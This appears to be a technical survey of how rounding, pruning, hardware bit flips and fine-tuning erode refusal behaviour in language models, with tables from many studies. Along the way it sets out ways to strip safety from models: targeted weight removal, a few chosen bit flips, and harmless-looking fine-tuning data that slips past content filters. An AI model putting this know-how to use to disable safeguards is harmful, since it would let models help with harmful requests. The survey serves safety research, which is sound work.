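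AWQ might bring the problem back in another form, because it protects the weights that multiply large inputs. If refusal depends on small inputs, AWQ could protect the wrong weights. Kadadekar found that neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others in the AWQ and GPTQ copies, which is consistent with this explanation. But copies that still refused harmful requests showed the same pattern, so it doesn't explain why only some copies failed.

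### Whether other scores give a warning

Someone who compresses a model usually checks its perplexity or a few benchmark scores. For the attention cache, perplexity gives more warning than Xu and colleagues suggest. These are the refusal rates and perplexities from some of their tests:

| Model and cache precision | Refusal rate before and after | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 63.1% → 61.9% | 5.2 → 5.4 |
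| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 bits | 91.9% → 74.6% | 5.3 → 6.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 bits | 96.9% → 55.8% | 5.5 → 27.4 |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3 bits | 93.8% → 47.7% | 6.9 → 62.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3 bits | 93.1% → 96.3% | 6.4 → 31.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | 99.0% → 8.1% | 7.7 → 2,589 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 bits | 99.0% → 10.0% | 6.5 → 44,985 |

Whenever the refusal rate on these prompts fell by more than 20 points, perplexity rose about fivefold or more, so checking perplexity would have revealed all of those failures. Yi is the best example of a loss that perplexity might miss, because its refusal rate fell by 17 points while its perplexity rose by only 25%. Perplexity can also raise a false alarm, as it did for Llama, which refused slightly more often after rounding.

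Perplexity is less useful for rounded weights, because the shifts in behaviour are smaller and don't follow it. At half the real rounding error, compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points in Kaya's Llama-3.2-3B, while the model's perplexity on the original model's replies rose by only about 0.5%. MXFP4 raised Qwen2.5-3B's perplexity more than any other working format but left its behaviour in the forced start almost unchanged.

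Benchmark scores can also hold steady while refusal falls. Kadadekar compared three measures of text quality with the refusal results and found nine compressed copies whose quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved while refusal fell by at least 10 points. Seven of the nine were made with AWQ or GPTQ. All nine still fit this pattern after a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 items.

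The quality scores may be unreliable. Llama-3.2-1B's BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference text, rose by more than 8 points under AWQ and GPTQ. Rounding is unlikely to make a model that much better, so the increase may reflect a change in style.

Kadadekar also reports that every pairing of a quality measure with a safety measure was positively correlated in some of the six models and negatively correlated in others. Two unrelated measures would show mixed signs across six models about 97% of the time, so the finding shows that quality is an unreliable guide to refusal, but not that it is actively misleading.

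A model's failures before compression may be a better guide to some of its failures afterwards. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) studied the mistakes that AI agents make when they call software tools. Rounding mostly made existing mistakes more common, and only 0.18% were of a new kind. This is what we would expect if random changes mainly flip decisions with small margins. The cache results partly fit this pattern. Mistral-7B, which originally refused only 63% of blatant requests, had many more flips at 4 bits than Gemma, which refused 99%. But Qwen2.5-7B also refused 99% and then collapsed, so a high original refusal rate doesn't rule out a breakdown.

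Measuring a model's internal activations hasn't provided a reliable warning either. Prosvirnin and colleagues estimated which words a model's activations favoured just before the reply, and measured how well danger-related words separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit rounding reduced this score from 0.895 to 0.854 (0.5 is chance). They interpret such changes as hidden weakening, but the share of harmful answers fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%.

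The refusal direction is no more informative about which models will refuse less. In Kaya's tests, the default 4-bit error moved Qwen2.5-3B's activations away from refusal, as expected, but so did MXFP4 and one of the Gaussian errors, neither of which made the model more compliant. In Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies, the refusal direction kept a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original, even in the Llama-3.2-1B copy whose refusal rate fell by 68 points.

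## Removing weights and random hardware faults

Rounding changes almost every weight slightly. Pruning sets some weights to zero and leaves most of the others unchanged, while a hardware fault may change only one weight, sometimes by a very large factor. With both pruning and hardware faults, the main difficulty is distinguishing a model that has lost only its refusals from one that has lost all its abilities.

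### Which weights pruning removes

Developers prune models to save memory or computation. Removing whole layers often harms a model's abilities so much that it needs retraining, but methods that remove individual weights usually don't require this. They score every weight and set the lowest-scoring ones to zero. The share of weights removed is called the sparsity, and 50% is a common target.

*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) describes the three pruning methods that vLLM supports: magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT. Magnitude pruning ranks all the weights in a matrix together. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input, which is the L2 norm of the values that the input takes over some sample text. It ranks these scores only within each row, so every output loses the same share of its weights.

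SparseGPT also considers whether the other weights could compensate for a removal. Its score for a weight w on input j is

w² / [(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ,

where X holds the inputs from the sample text and λ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. Leaving λ aside, this is the squared error that would remain in the output if the other weights compensated as well as possible. SparseGPT works through the matrix in blocks, typically 128 columns wide, and adjusts the remaining weights as it goes.

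The three methods can give completely different results. In a row of four weights, for example, the first two inputs might be nearly the same (a cosine similarity of 0.9), while the other two are unrelated to any other input.

| Weight | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Magnitude score | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Wanda score | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
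| SparseGPT score | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

Magnitude pruning removes the 0.2 weight, even though it multiplies the largest input, and causes a squared error of 0.64. Wanda removes the 0.4 weight, which causes an error of 0.16. SparseGPT removes the 0.6 weight and raises the 0.7 weight to 1.24, which reduces the error to 0.07 because the first input can approximate the second.

Sparsity is a misleading horizontal axis, much as the number of bits is for rounding. Magnitude pruning takes the smallest weights first, so the early removals hardly change the matrix. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the length of the change relative to the matrix is:

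| Sparsity | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of change | 2% | 7% | 12% | 19% | 27% |

At 20% sparsity, magnitude pruning changes the weights less than the default 4-bit rounding does (about 9%). At 50%, it changes them almost three times as much as the rounding does. Wanda removes some larger weights, so its changes are somewhat bigger than those of magnitude pruning at the same sparsity.

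### Safety at rising sparsity

In an early study, light pruning appeared to make some chat models more resistant to jailbreaks. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, used Wanda to prune the attention layers of three 7-billion-parameter chat models, then tested them on 225 harmful tasks, each placed inside ten different jailbreak prompts. Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna refused more often as sparsity rose to 20%, with an average gain of 8.5% for Llama-2, but less often at 30%. Mistral's refusal rate barely changed.

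The gain can't come from gibberish, because Hasan and colleagues counted irrelevant and incomplete replies as successful attacks. They think pruning helps a model generalise, so that the jailbreak's cover story distracts it less. But a model that had become slightly worse at role-play would give the same results. Kaya's 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B also refused more jailbreaks, along with more harmless requests written in the same style.

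The other tests in that study add little. When the team put AdvBench requests inside jailbreak prompts, Llama-2 refused 5,699 of 5,720 before pruning and 5,706 at 20% sparsity. Attacks with automatically optimised suffixes succeeded on 4 of 10 requests against the original model, none at 30% sparsity and 4 at 40%. Hasan and colleagues report the result at 30% as significant (p = 0.03). Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples better, gives p = 0.09, and testing four levels of sparsity made a chance result more likely.

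Egashira and colleagues mainly studied models that an attacker had tampered with, but they also pruned five ordinary chat models for comparison. They gave each model 300 harmful requests. A judge model rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counted as a successful attack. At 20% sparsity, no pruning method changed any model's attack success rate by more than 1.7 percentage points.

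The table shows the results of removing half the weights, with the average score on five ability benchmarks in brackets. In the last column, Wanda removed two of every four consecutive weights, a pattern called 2:4 that some chips can process faster.

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda | Wanda, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 (71.2) | 5.7 (24.6) | 17.3 (58.1) | 22.0 (57.0) | 29.0 (37.6) |
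| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3 (67.3) | 4.7 (22.5) | 14.3 (46.3) | 16.3 (44.8) | 29.3 (22.1) |
| Mistral-7B | 43.7 (58.2) | 33.3 (42.6) | 54.7 (47.8) | 53.3 (47.2) | 70.0 (32.2) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0 (63.3) | 4.0 (40.7) | 5.0 (49.7) | 3.7 (51.5) | 21.7 (36.1) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 (70.3) | 0.3 (56.6) | 0.3 (61.4) | 1.7 (62.3) | 6.0 (47.5) |

SparseGPT and ordinary Wanda raised the attack success rate by 7 to 14 points in Qwen, Llama and Mistral, but by at most 2 points in OLMo and Gemma. OLMo's rate jumped to 21.7% under the 2:4 pattern, although the sparsity was still 50%. The pattern does more damage because it removes two weights from every group of four, even when all four are important.

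These results are weak evidence about the shape of the safety loss. Under Wanda, attacks on Qwen succeeded 7.7, 9.3 and 22.0% of the time at 0, 20 and 50% sparsity. Plotted against sparsity, the success rate rises about five times as steeply between 20 and 50% as between 0 and 20%. Plotted against the estimated size of the change for magnitude pruning, the second rise is only about two and a half times as steep as the first, so part of the bend comes from the choice of horizontal axis. There could also be a sudden jump anywhere between 20 and 50% sparsity.

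Larger models lost less of their safety behaviour. Removing 50% of the weights with Wanda raised the attack success rate by 14.3 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but by only 0.7 points in the 14-billion version and 2.7 points in the 32-billion version.

The sample text used for pruning also affects how much safety is lost. Chhabra and Khalili pruned Llama-3-8B to 50% with Wanda and attacked it with adversarial suffixes. The attack success rate rose from 1% to 13% when Wanda's sample text consisted of ordinary instructions, but only to 4% when it consisted of harmful requests and refusals. For Llama-2-7B, the rate rose from 9% to 24% with ordinary instructions and to 13% with harmful requests and refusals. Wanda keeps the weights that are active on its sample text, so it is less likely to keep weights that matter only for refusal when that text is ordinary.

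### Safer or broken

Magnitude pruning at 50% seems to have made Qwen, Llama and Mistral safer. For Qwen, the improvement from 7.7% to 5.7% amounts to six requests out of 300. Its scores also fell to zero on school maths problems (from 80.1%) and on a programming test (from 68.9%). A model this damaged is unlikely to give coherent help with a crime. It refused only 1.2% of harmless questions, so it hadn't started refusing everything. Many of its replies to harmful requests were probably neither refusals nor answers.

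SparseGPT preserved much more of Qwen's ability, with an average of 58.1, but the model's attack success rate more than doubled to 17.3%. The broken copy had a lower attack success rate, so it would look safer by that measure alone.

However, a low ability score doesn't guarantee a low attack success rate. Llama averaged 22.5 on the benchmarks after magnitude pruning and 22.1 after 2:4 pruning with Wanda, while random guessing would average about 15. Yet the judge found harmful content in 4.7% of replies from the magnitude-pruned copy and 29.3% from the Wanda copy. The Wanda copy solved only 1.6% of the maths problems, so its harmful instructions may well have been wrong, but it was evidently still fluent enough to write them.

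Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, tried to make Mistral-7B safer by removing about 3% of its weights. They compared removing the same proportion everywhere in one pass with removing weights in stages while searching for the best places to cut.

| Version of Mistral-7B | Unsafe replies | Harmless prompts refused | General quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
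| Pruned in one pass | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Pruned in stages | 1.2% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

Pruning in one pass halved the number of unsafe replies because it left the model incoherent. Pruning in stages kept the model coherent and almost eliminated unsafe replies, but the model then refused twice as many harmless prompts as before. Only part of this drop in unsafe replies can come from better judgement about which requests are harmful.

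Keyword scoring can also err in the opposite direction, by counting damaged output as compliance. When Chhabra and Khalili searched for refusal phrases in the replies of Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate was 16% for the original model, 17% after pruning to 50% with Wanda, and 60% after magnitude pruning. This test omitted the chat template, the markers that normally surround a user's request. In another test that included the template, the magnitude-pruned model's rate was only 1%, even though the sampling settings were chosen to weaken refusal, so the model could clearly still refuse in the format used in its safety training. Without that format, some of the apparent compliance may have been rambling that contained no refusal phrase.

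### Removing weights chosen for their role

Ordinary pruning tries to remove the weights that matter least. Wei and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights that matter most to safety, and traced safety behaviour to under 3% of a model's weights. Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, built on that work by setting various selections of weights to zero in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which normally refuses nearly all plain harmful requests. They then gave the model 100 such requests.

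| Share of weights removed | 0.04% | 0.19% | 0.23% | 1.87% | 2.95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 20% | 53% | 58% | 86% | 91% |
| Ability (originally 52.2%) | 52.0% | 51.6% | 51.3% | 49.7% | 47.1% |

Removing 0.19% of the weights eliminated more than half of the model's refusals and barely reduced its measured ability. For comparison, each method that Egashira and colleagues tested changed the attack success rate by less than 2 points when it removed 20% of the weights. Karamat and Chamon's results show no harmless initial range, since refusals fall steeply from the start and then level off. But the five points don't form a true curve, because the weights selected come from different parts of the model. They also identified refusals by looking for set phrases, which would count gibberish as a non-refusal, though the high ability scores make widespread gibberish unlikely.

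Karamat and Chamon leave a comparison with random removal to future work. Random removal would probably do less, because if safety depends on a particular 3% of the weights, removing 3% at random takes out only about 3% of that set. Removing most of the set by chance would require removing most of the model. Still, removing 3% at random takes out large weights as well as small ones and changes a matrix by about 17% of its length, nearly twice the default 4-bit error.

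The ability to write harmful answers seems to depend on a much smaller set of weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Setting 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights to zero (40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model) sharply reduced harmful answers under jailbreaks, but removing random weights of similar magnitude did not.

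The pruned models kept most of their general ability. Their ability to follow instructions declined the most, and they refused more harmless requests, such as questions about personal finance. The extra refusals don't fully explain the drop in harmful answers, which was still sharp when the team also removed the models' ability to refuse. Those models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text. The low rate of harmful answers in this case does come from a kind of breakage, though it is mostly confined to harmful topics.

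Orgad and colleagues identified weights using a single kind of harm, such as malware, and found that removing them also affected other kinds, such as hate speech. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. Removing weights that support refusal left the ability to write harmful answers intact. Refusing and writing harmful answers therefore depend largely on different weights, which may help explain why untargeted damage can either raise or lower the attack success rate.

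The separation isn't a general property of language models. Orgad and colleagues couldn't remove factual knowledge as cleanly with the same approach. Across OLMo-3-7B's training checkpoints, harmful generation became separable gradually, and before the DPO stage most of the effect disappeared if the team also removed refusal. The team describes the weights as necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers, since a model that keeps only those weights can't produce language.

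### Flipped bits

Memory chips and processors occasionally flip a bit, for example when a high-energy particle strikes them. Engineers call this a soft error. Many memory chips correct single flipped bits automatically, but not all hardware has full protection.

How much damage a flip does depends mostly on which bit it hits. Many models store their weights in a 16-bit format called bf16, with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The value of a normal number is

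± (1 + fraction/128) × 2^(exponent − 127).

The closest bf16 number to 0.01 has exponent 120 and fraction 36, which gives 1.28125 × 2⁻⁷, or about 0.01001. Flipping one of its bits has these effects:

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.01007 |
| Sign bit | −0.01001 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.02 |
| Third-lowest exponent bit | 0.16 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 5 × 10⁻²² |
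| Highest exponent bit | 3 × 10³⁶ |

The first flip changes the weight by 0.6%, far less than 4-bit rounding usually does. Flipping any one of four exponent bits shrinks the weight at least 256-fold, which has much the same effect as pruning it. Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, and the result can overwhelm every other value in the calculation. Any normal weight between −2 and 2 has a zero in that position, so for almost every weight in a model, one of the sixteen possible flips could be catastrophic.

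Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested such faults in three models of 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters on 13 tasks. In each run, they flipped one random bit in either a weight or an activation. The values were in float16, another 16-bit format. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most 4.25 points on multiple-choice reasoning tasks and 5.01 points on tasks that require a written answer.

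Those modest averages combine many harmless faults with a few severe ones. In one test of Phi-3.5-mini on yes-or-no questions, flipping the highest exponent bit of an activation cut accuracy from 84% to 63%, while flipping any other bit left it above 80%. A random flip hits the highest exponent bit one time in sixteen, so that 21-point loss alone would lower average accuracy by 1.3 points, which matches Phi's loss on that task when the flipped bit was random. Flipping two bits of the same weight instead of one raised Phi's average loss over the 13 tasks from 1.6 points to 3.6, roughly what we would expect if most of the damage comes from the highest exponent bit, because two flips are twice as likely to hit it.

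Faults during training follow a similar pattern. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports an experiment with a 60-million-parameter model in which only flipped exponent bits had a measurable effect. Flipping the lower exponent bits raised the model's error, while flipping the higher ones made its output impossible to evaluate.

The number format determines how much a single bit flip can change a weight. In float16, which has five exponent bits, flipping the highest one multiplies a small weight by 65,536, compared with 2¹²⁸ in bf16. In an 8-bit integer format, no flip can change a number by more than about half the format's range. Huang and colleagues found that, as expected, integer formats recovered best from faults and bf16 recovered worst.

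Models stored as integers can still collapse. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested 500 copies of OPT-125M, a small 8-bit model, flipping each bit with a probability of 3 in 10,000, or roughly 200,000 flips per copy. Most copies had nearly normal perplexity, but in 26 (5.2%) it rose above 100. Tracing some of these failures revealed single flips that could reproduce the collapse alone.

Damage from random hardware faults can look gradual on average even when each failure is abrupt. If 5.2% of a model's copies fail at one fault rate and the faults act independently, about 41% (1 − 0.948¹⁰) would fail at ten times that rate. Average performance would decline smoothly as the fault rate rose, even if almost every copy were either nearly normal or ruined. Averaging over random directions of weight noise can hide sudden failures in the same way.

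### Whether faults affect refusal separately

These fault experiments measured accuracy, training error or perplexity, not refusal. There seems to be no published test of refusal under random bit errors, so it is unknown whether safety behaviour fails before, after or at the same time as general ability.

Random faults in the weights seem unlikely to remove refusal alone. Most bit flips change a weight too little to matter, while a flip that turns 0.01 into 3 × 10³⁶ is likely to spoil replies of every kind. Few random flips fall between those extremes, and fewer still would land on weights that matter specifically for refusal. Karamat and Chamon had to remove all of their 0.19% of weights, some 13 million, to get their result, and a random flip would hit one of those weights only about once in 500 times. By contrast, Coalson and colleagues (2024) jailbroke models with fewer than 25 deliberately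 chosen bit flips and largely preserved the models' other abilities.

Brief faults in the activations could be more selective. When Phi answered yes-or-no questions, a fault reduced accuracy by 1.3 points if it occurred while the model was processing the prompt, by 4.7 points if it occurred while the model was computing the first token of the reply, and not at all if it occurred later. The first token determines the answer to these questions, and the first few tokens of a chat model's reply strongly influence whether it refuses. A fault at that moment could make the model comply with a request it would otherwise have refused, without affecting how it handles the next one.

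## How refusal declines during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to make particular replies more probable, whereas rounding, pruning and noise change them without regard to the model's replies. Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when every reply in the training data is harmless.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, and its harmfulness rate on test requests rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. Ordinary instruction data caused smaller losses of safety. According to *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), refusal fell within the first few training steps, while general abilities survived. Later studies show the decline in more detail because they tested models at intervals during training or varied the amount of data.

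### Why harmless examples can weaken refusal

The refusal margin m helps explain the cause in a simplified case where a model can begin its reply only by refusing or answering. The model refuses with probability σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Fine-tuning on an answer reduces the loss −log P(answer) = log(1 + eᵐ), whose slope with respect to m is also σ(m). So the more likely the model is to refuse a prompt, the more strongly training on an answer pushes the margin down.

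| Training prompt | Margin | Probability of refusal, and push on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless and ordinary | −3 | 0.05 |
| Harmless but alarming | 1 | 0.73 |
| Harmful | 4 | 0.98 |

Training a model to answer an alarming but harmless prompt pushes it away from refusal about fifteen times as hard as training it on an ordinary prompt. This push acts on the prompt's own refusal margin, and it makes the model more likely to answer harmful requests only if their margins depend on the same weights. They must to some extent, since a few shared directions in the activations control refusal of many kinds of request. This account is simplified, because a real reply has many tokens and training on each of them changes the weights.

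In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models for 300 steps on ordinary instructions, on harmless prompts worded so that the model was more likely to refuse them, or on openly harmful examples. A judge model then scored replies to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Harmless prompts that invite refusal | Harmful examples |
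|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

A content filter flagged none of the training examples used for the middle column. Llama-3.1-8B refused 34.2% of the prompts in those examples before fine-tuning and 1.9% afterwards, while its refusal rate on other ordinary instructions rose only slightly, from 3.0% to 3.5%.

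Whether the change spreads to harmful requests depends on what else the model can learn from the data. When a superficial cue marked the alarming prompts, Llama-3.1-8B could learn to ignore the cue, and its attack success rate after training was 5%. Without such a cue, the rate was 69%, although the model had initially refused the two sets of prompts about equally often (94% and 91%). Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is large.

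The team also trained the model to refuse the same prompts, to confirm that the answers caused the damage. The resulting models refused 66.5% or 100% of ordinary instructions, depending on how varied the training refusals were. They also refused every harmful request, but the team acknowledges that, because the models refused so many ordinary instructions, this doesn't show whether they could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

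The decline may also depend on how closely the fine-tuning data resembles the original safety training data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* tested this by safety-training Llama-2-7B on data chosen to be more or less similar to the later fine-tuning data. Attack success was up to 10.33 percentage points higher when the similarity was high than when it was low. The paper suggests that refusal learned from a narrow set of examples is easier to overwrite with similar examples.

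Choosing particular harmless examples has a much larger effect. In the same study, fine-tuning on 100 similar list-style examples from a standard instruction dataset raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmfulness from 0% to 56.3%, compared with 75.0% for 100 openly harmful examples. A filter that looks only for harmful content would therefore miss much of the risk.

Another possible cause of the decline is gradient conflict, in which a training example pushes the weights in the opposite direction from safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports experiments with full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary samples. Choosing the samples with the least conflict lowered the attack success rate from 83.0% to 54.2% in one condition, but the rate stayed above 52% in every condition. Conflict seems to worsen the decline in refusal without being necessary for it.

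### Harmful fine-tuning as it happens

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it trained on ten harmful examples. They first found k activation directions that control refusal in the original model and stored them as the columns of a matrix B. If a harmful prompt produces the activation h, the length of Bᵀh measures how strongly the prompt activates those directions. At later checkpoints they searched for the refusal directions again, which gave a new matrix Bₜ, and calculated

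drift = 1 − ‖BᵀBₜ‖* / k,

where ‖ ‖* is the sum of the singular values. For a single direction, drift is one minus the absolute cosine similarity between the old direction and the new one. A direction that has turned by 60 degrees has a drift of 0.5.

Harmful prompts activated the original refusal directions less and less during training, and the drift rose steadily. The attack success rate closely followed these changes. Refusal therefore declined steeply over training, but with no sign of a sudden break inside the model. This is what we would expect if a steady internal change makes the model switch from refusing to answering different requests at different times.

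The evidence comes from one model, and the strength of these activations is not the same as a refusal margin. The model may also still recognise harm, since fine-tuning on harmful instructions barely changed the harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues measured.

Other curves track the decline by epoch (one pass through the training data) rather than by gradient step. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful data rose from 1.5% before training to nearly 100% within 20 epochs. The paper describes this as gradual erosion and also as an almost complete collapse. Measurements taken once per epoch can't show which description is right, because a single epoch may contain more than the six gradient steps in which Llama-2-7B-Chat lost most of its refusals.

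Both of these curves show how long training took. Determining how far a model's weights can move before refusal declines requires measuring the changes in the weights themselves.

### Drift under benign fine-tuning

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, provide such a measure. They first fine-tuned a copy of each model on harmful examples and subtracted the original weights θ₀ from the result. The difference V is a "danger direction". They then fine-tuned the original model on ordinary instructions and, after t steps, calculated its movement along V:

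p(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖.

If the weights had only two coordinates and moved by (3, 4), and V pointed along the first coordinate, p would be 3, although the total distance moved would be 5. By design, p excludes movement at right angles to V.

When Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a standard instruction dataset, its movement along V (p) rose quickly from 0 to 6, while its average safety score from a reward model fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. The curve is threshold-like when plotted against p. It would look less sharp against training steps, because most of the safety loss came after the movement had slowed.

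Runs with different amounts of data show a similar bend. These are the final values for Qwen3-8B trained on Alpaca, another instruction dataset:

| Training examples | Movement along V | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | About 5 |
| 3,000 | About 8 | 3.8 |
| 50,000 | About 12 | −0.3 |

The score falls by roughly 0.15 per unit over the first 8 units and by 1.0 per unit over the next 4, about seven times as fast. Each run made ten passes through its data, so the run with more examples had almost 17 times as many training steps, but it moved only one and a half times as far along V. This makes the number of examples a poor substitute for distance. The table has only two trained endpoints, from separate runs, which isn't enough to tell where the decline becomes steeper.

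Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that refusal declined in two phases in five of six combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B trained on Alpaca, where refusal declined more evenly. Refusal in the same model declined in two phases when it was trained on Dolly, so the shape of the decline depends on the training data as well as the model.

Their explanation is that benign training gradually carries the weights towards the harmful model. There is some causal support for this, because moving the original weights in a straight line along V consistently reduced safety. (The sensitivity varied along that line, so this distance curve for harmful training isn't a perfectly even slope either.)

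But almost any supervised fine-tuning might move the weights somewhat along V, because V also includes the general effects of training on question-and-answer pairs. The team made its comparison "safety direction" with DPO, a different training method, which may partly explain why benign training hardly moved the weights along that direction.

The safety score also can't show whether the change inside the model has the same bend. The score is continuous, but it is based on finished replies, and a reply changes abruptly when its opening switches from a refusal to an answer. The margin by which the model favours refusing over answering could fall steadily and still produce the same two phases.

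If movement along V matters, the examples that cause the most movement should weaken safety the most. The team ranked harmless Dolly examples by how far a training step on each would move the weights towards danger and away from safety, then fine-tuned separate models on groups of 1,000. The table gives each model's attack success rate.

| Model | Riskiest group | Second | Third | Fourth | Least risky |
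|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71% | 29% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 57% | 37% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 45% | 15% | 5% | 3% | 0.4% |

The groups are the same size and contain only ordinary data, so these differences come from the choice of examples. The team used a learning rate ten times that of the drift experiments to increase the damage. A lower rate would probably do less harm with any of the groups.

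### Doses of harmless data

Wang, Hu and colleagues varied the dose directly. They kept the training set at 1,000 examples and changed how many were harmless prompts that invite refusal, with ordinary instructions making up the rest. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B after 1,000 steps:

| Prompts that invite refusal | 0 | 100 | 300 | 500 | 700 | 900 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
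| Attack success rate | 4% | 11% | 15% | 15% | 30% | 72% | 94% |
| Average harm score, 1 to 5 | 1.04 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.48 | 2.27 | 2.47 |

The first 700 of these prompts raise the attack success rate by 26 percentage points and the last 300 raise it by 64, so the curve is threshold-like when plotted against the number of examples. The rate comes from a search for refusal phrases, which can overstate compliance. The judge's harm score also starts to rise faster at the same point, but it reaches only 2.47, so many of the replies that weren't refusals can't have been very harmful.

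This experiment changes both the number of such prompts and their share of the data, and the number may matter more. When the team added 2,000 dialogue summaries to the full 1,000 prompts, the prompts' share fell to a third, but the attack success rate was 96%, compared with 15% at a 30% share in the table. Adding 2,000 maths problems instead gave a success rate of 56%, so the type of other data matters too.

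A second test kept the number of training examples at 100 and varied how often the model initially refused their prompts. As Llama-3.1-8B's initial refusal rate rose from 6% to 18%, 49% and 88%, its harm score after training rose from 1.07 to 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. The increase appears gradual but uneven, though four points from a single training seed can't rule out a distinct change in slope. It is consistent with the margin picture, in which the probability of refusal determines how strongly training pushes the model away from refusing.

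Refusal can also come back as training continues. When the training data contained a superficial cue, Llama-3.2-3B complied with harmful requests more often early in training, then largely recovered by step 300. A test at one checkpoint could have shown the loss or the recovery, but not both.

Medicine and law are common reasons to fine-tune a model, but there seems to be no checkpoint-by-checkpoint measurement of refusal in models tuned for either. The nearest evidence comes from Heimann and Jacob, who designed a training method for such text. In one legal dataset, citation strings take up 81% of the training loss and the answers that the model should learn take up only 5%. Their method gives each kind of token a share of the loss proportional to its token count raised to a power a:

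| Power a | Citations | Other prose | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Heimann and Jacob report that the amount of refusal lost changed steadily as they shifted the training loss in this way, even at equal task accuracy. So two models that have learned a task equally well can differ in how much refusal they lost. But the declines in refusal described earlier were measured in Qwen2.5-3B after training on school maths problems, and a medical or legal model may behave differently.

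### Learning rate, rank, epochs and averaging

The learning rate sets roughly how far each step moves the weights, so changing it stretches or compresses any curve plotted against steps. It can also change the curve's shape, because most runs vary the learning rate during training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) studied harmful fine-tuning in runs whose learning rate rose from zero over the first 337 steps. If the increase is linear, the learning rates of the first 34 steps add up to only 1% of the total for all 337. A decline in refusal exactly proportional to the distance the weights moved would therefore look flat at first and steep later when plotted against steps.

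The effects of fine-tuning don't speed up in proportion to the learning rate. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct relearned hazardous biological knowledge that earlier training had suppressed. One version needed 120 steps at the lowest learning rate and 20 steps at a rate thirty times higher. Another scored 30.7% on a multiple-choice test after 510 steps at the lowest rate, but 60.9% after about 126 steps at five times that rate. These results concern knowledge rather than refusal, but they show that the same protected model can look durable or fragile depending on the learning rate.

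The effect of a LoRA's rank is harder to isolate. Most software multiplies the weight update BA by s/r, where r is the rank and s is a constant that the user chooses. Raising the rank from 16 to 64 without changing s cuts that multiplier to a quarter, so a comparison of ranks can actually be a comparison of step sizes. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) tests both of these ranks on two choices of layers, but its curves average over the four combinations and so don't show the effect of rank alone.

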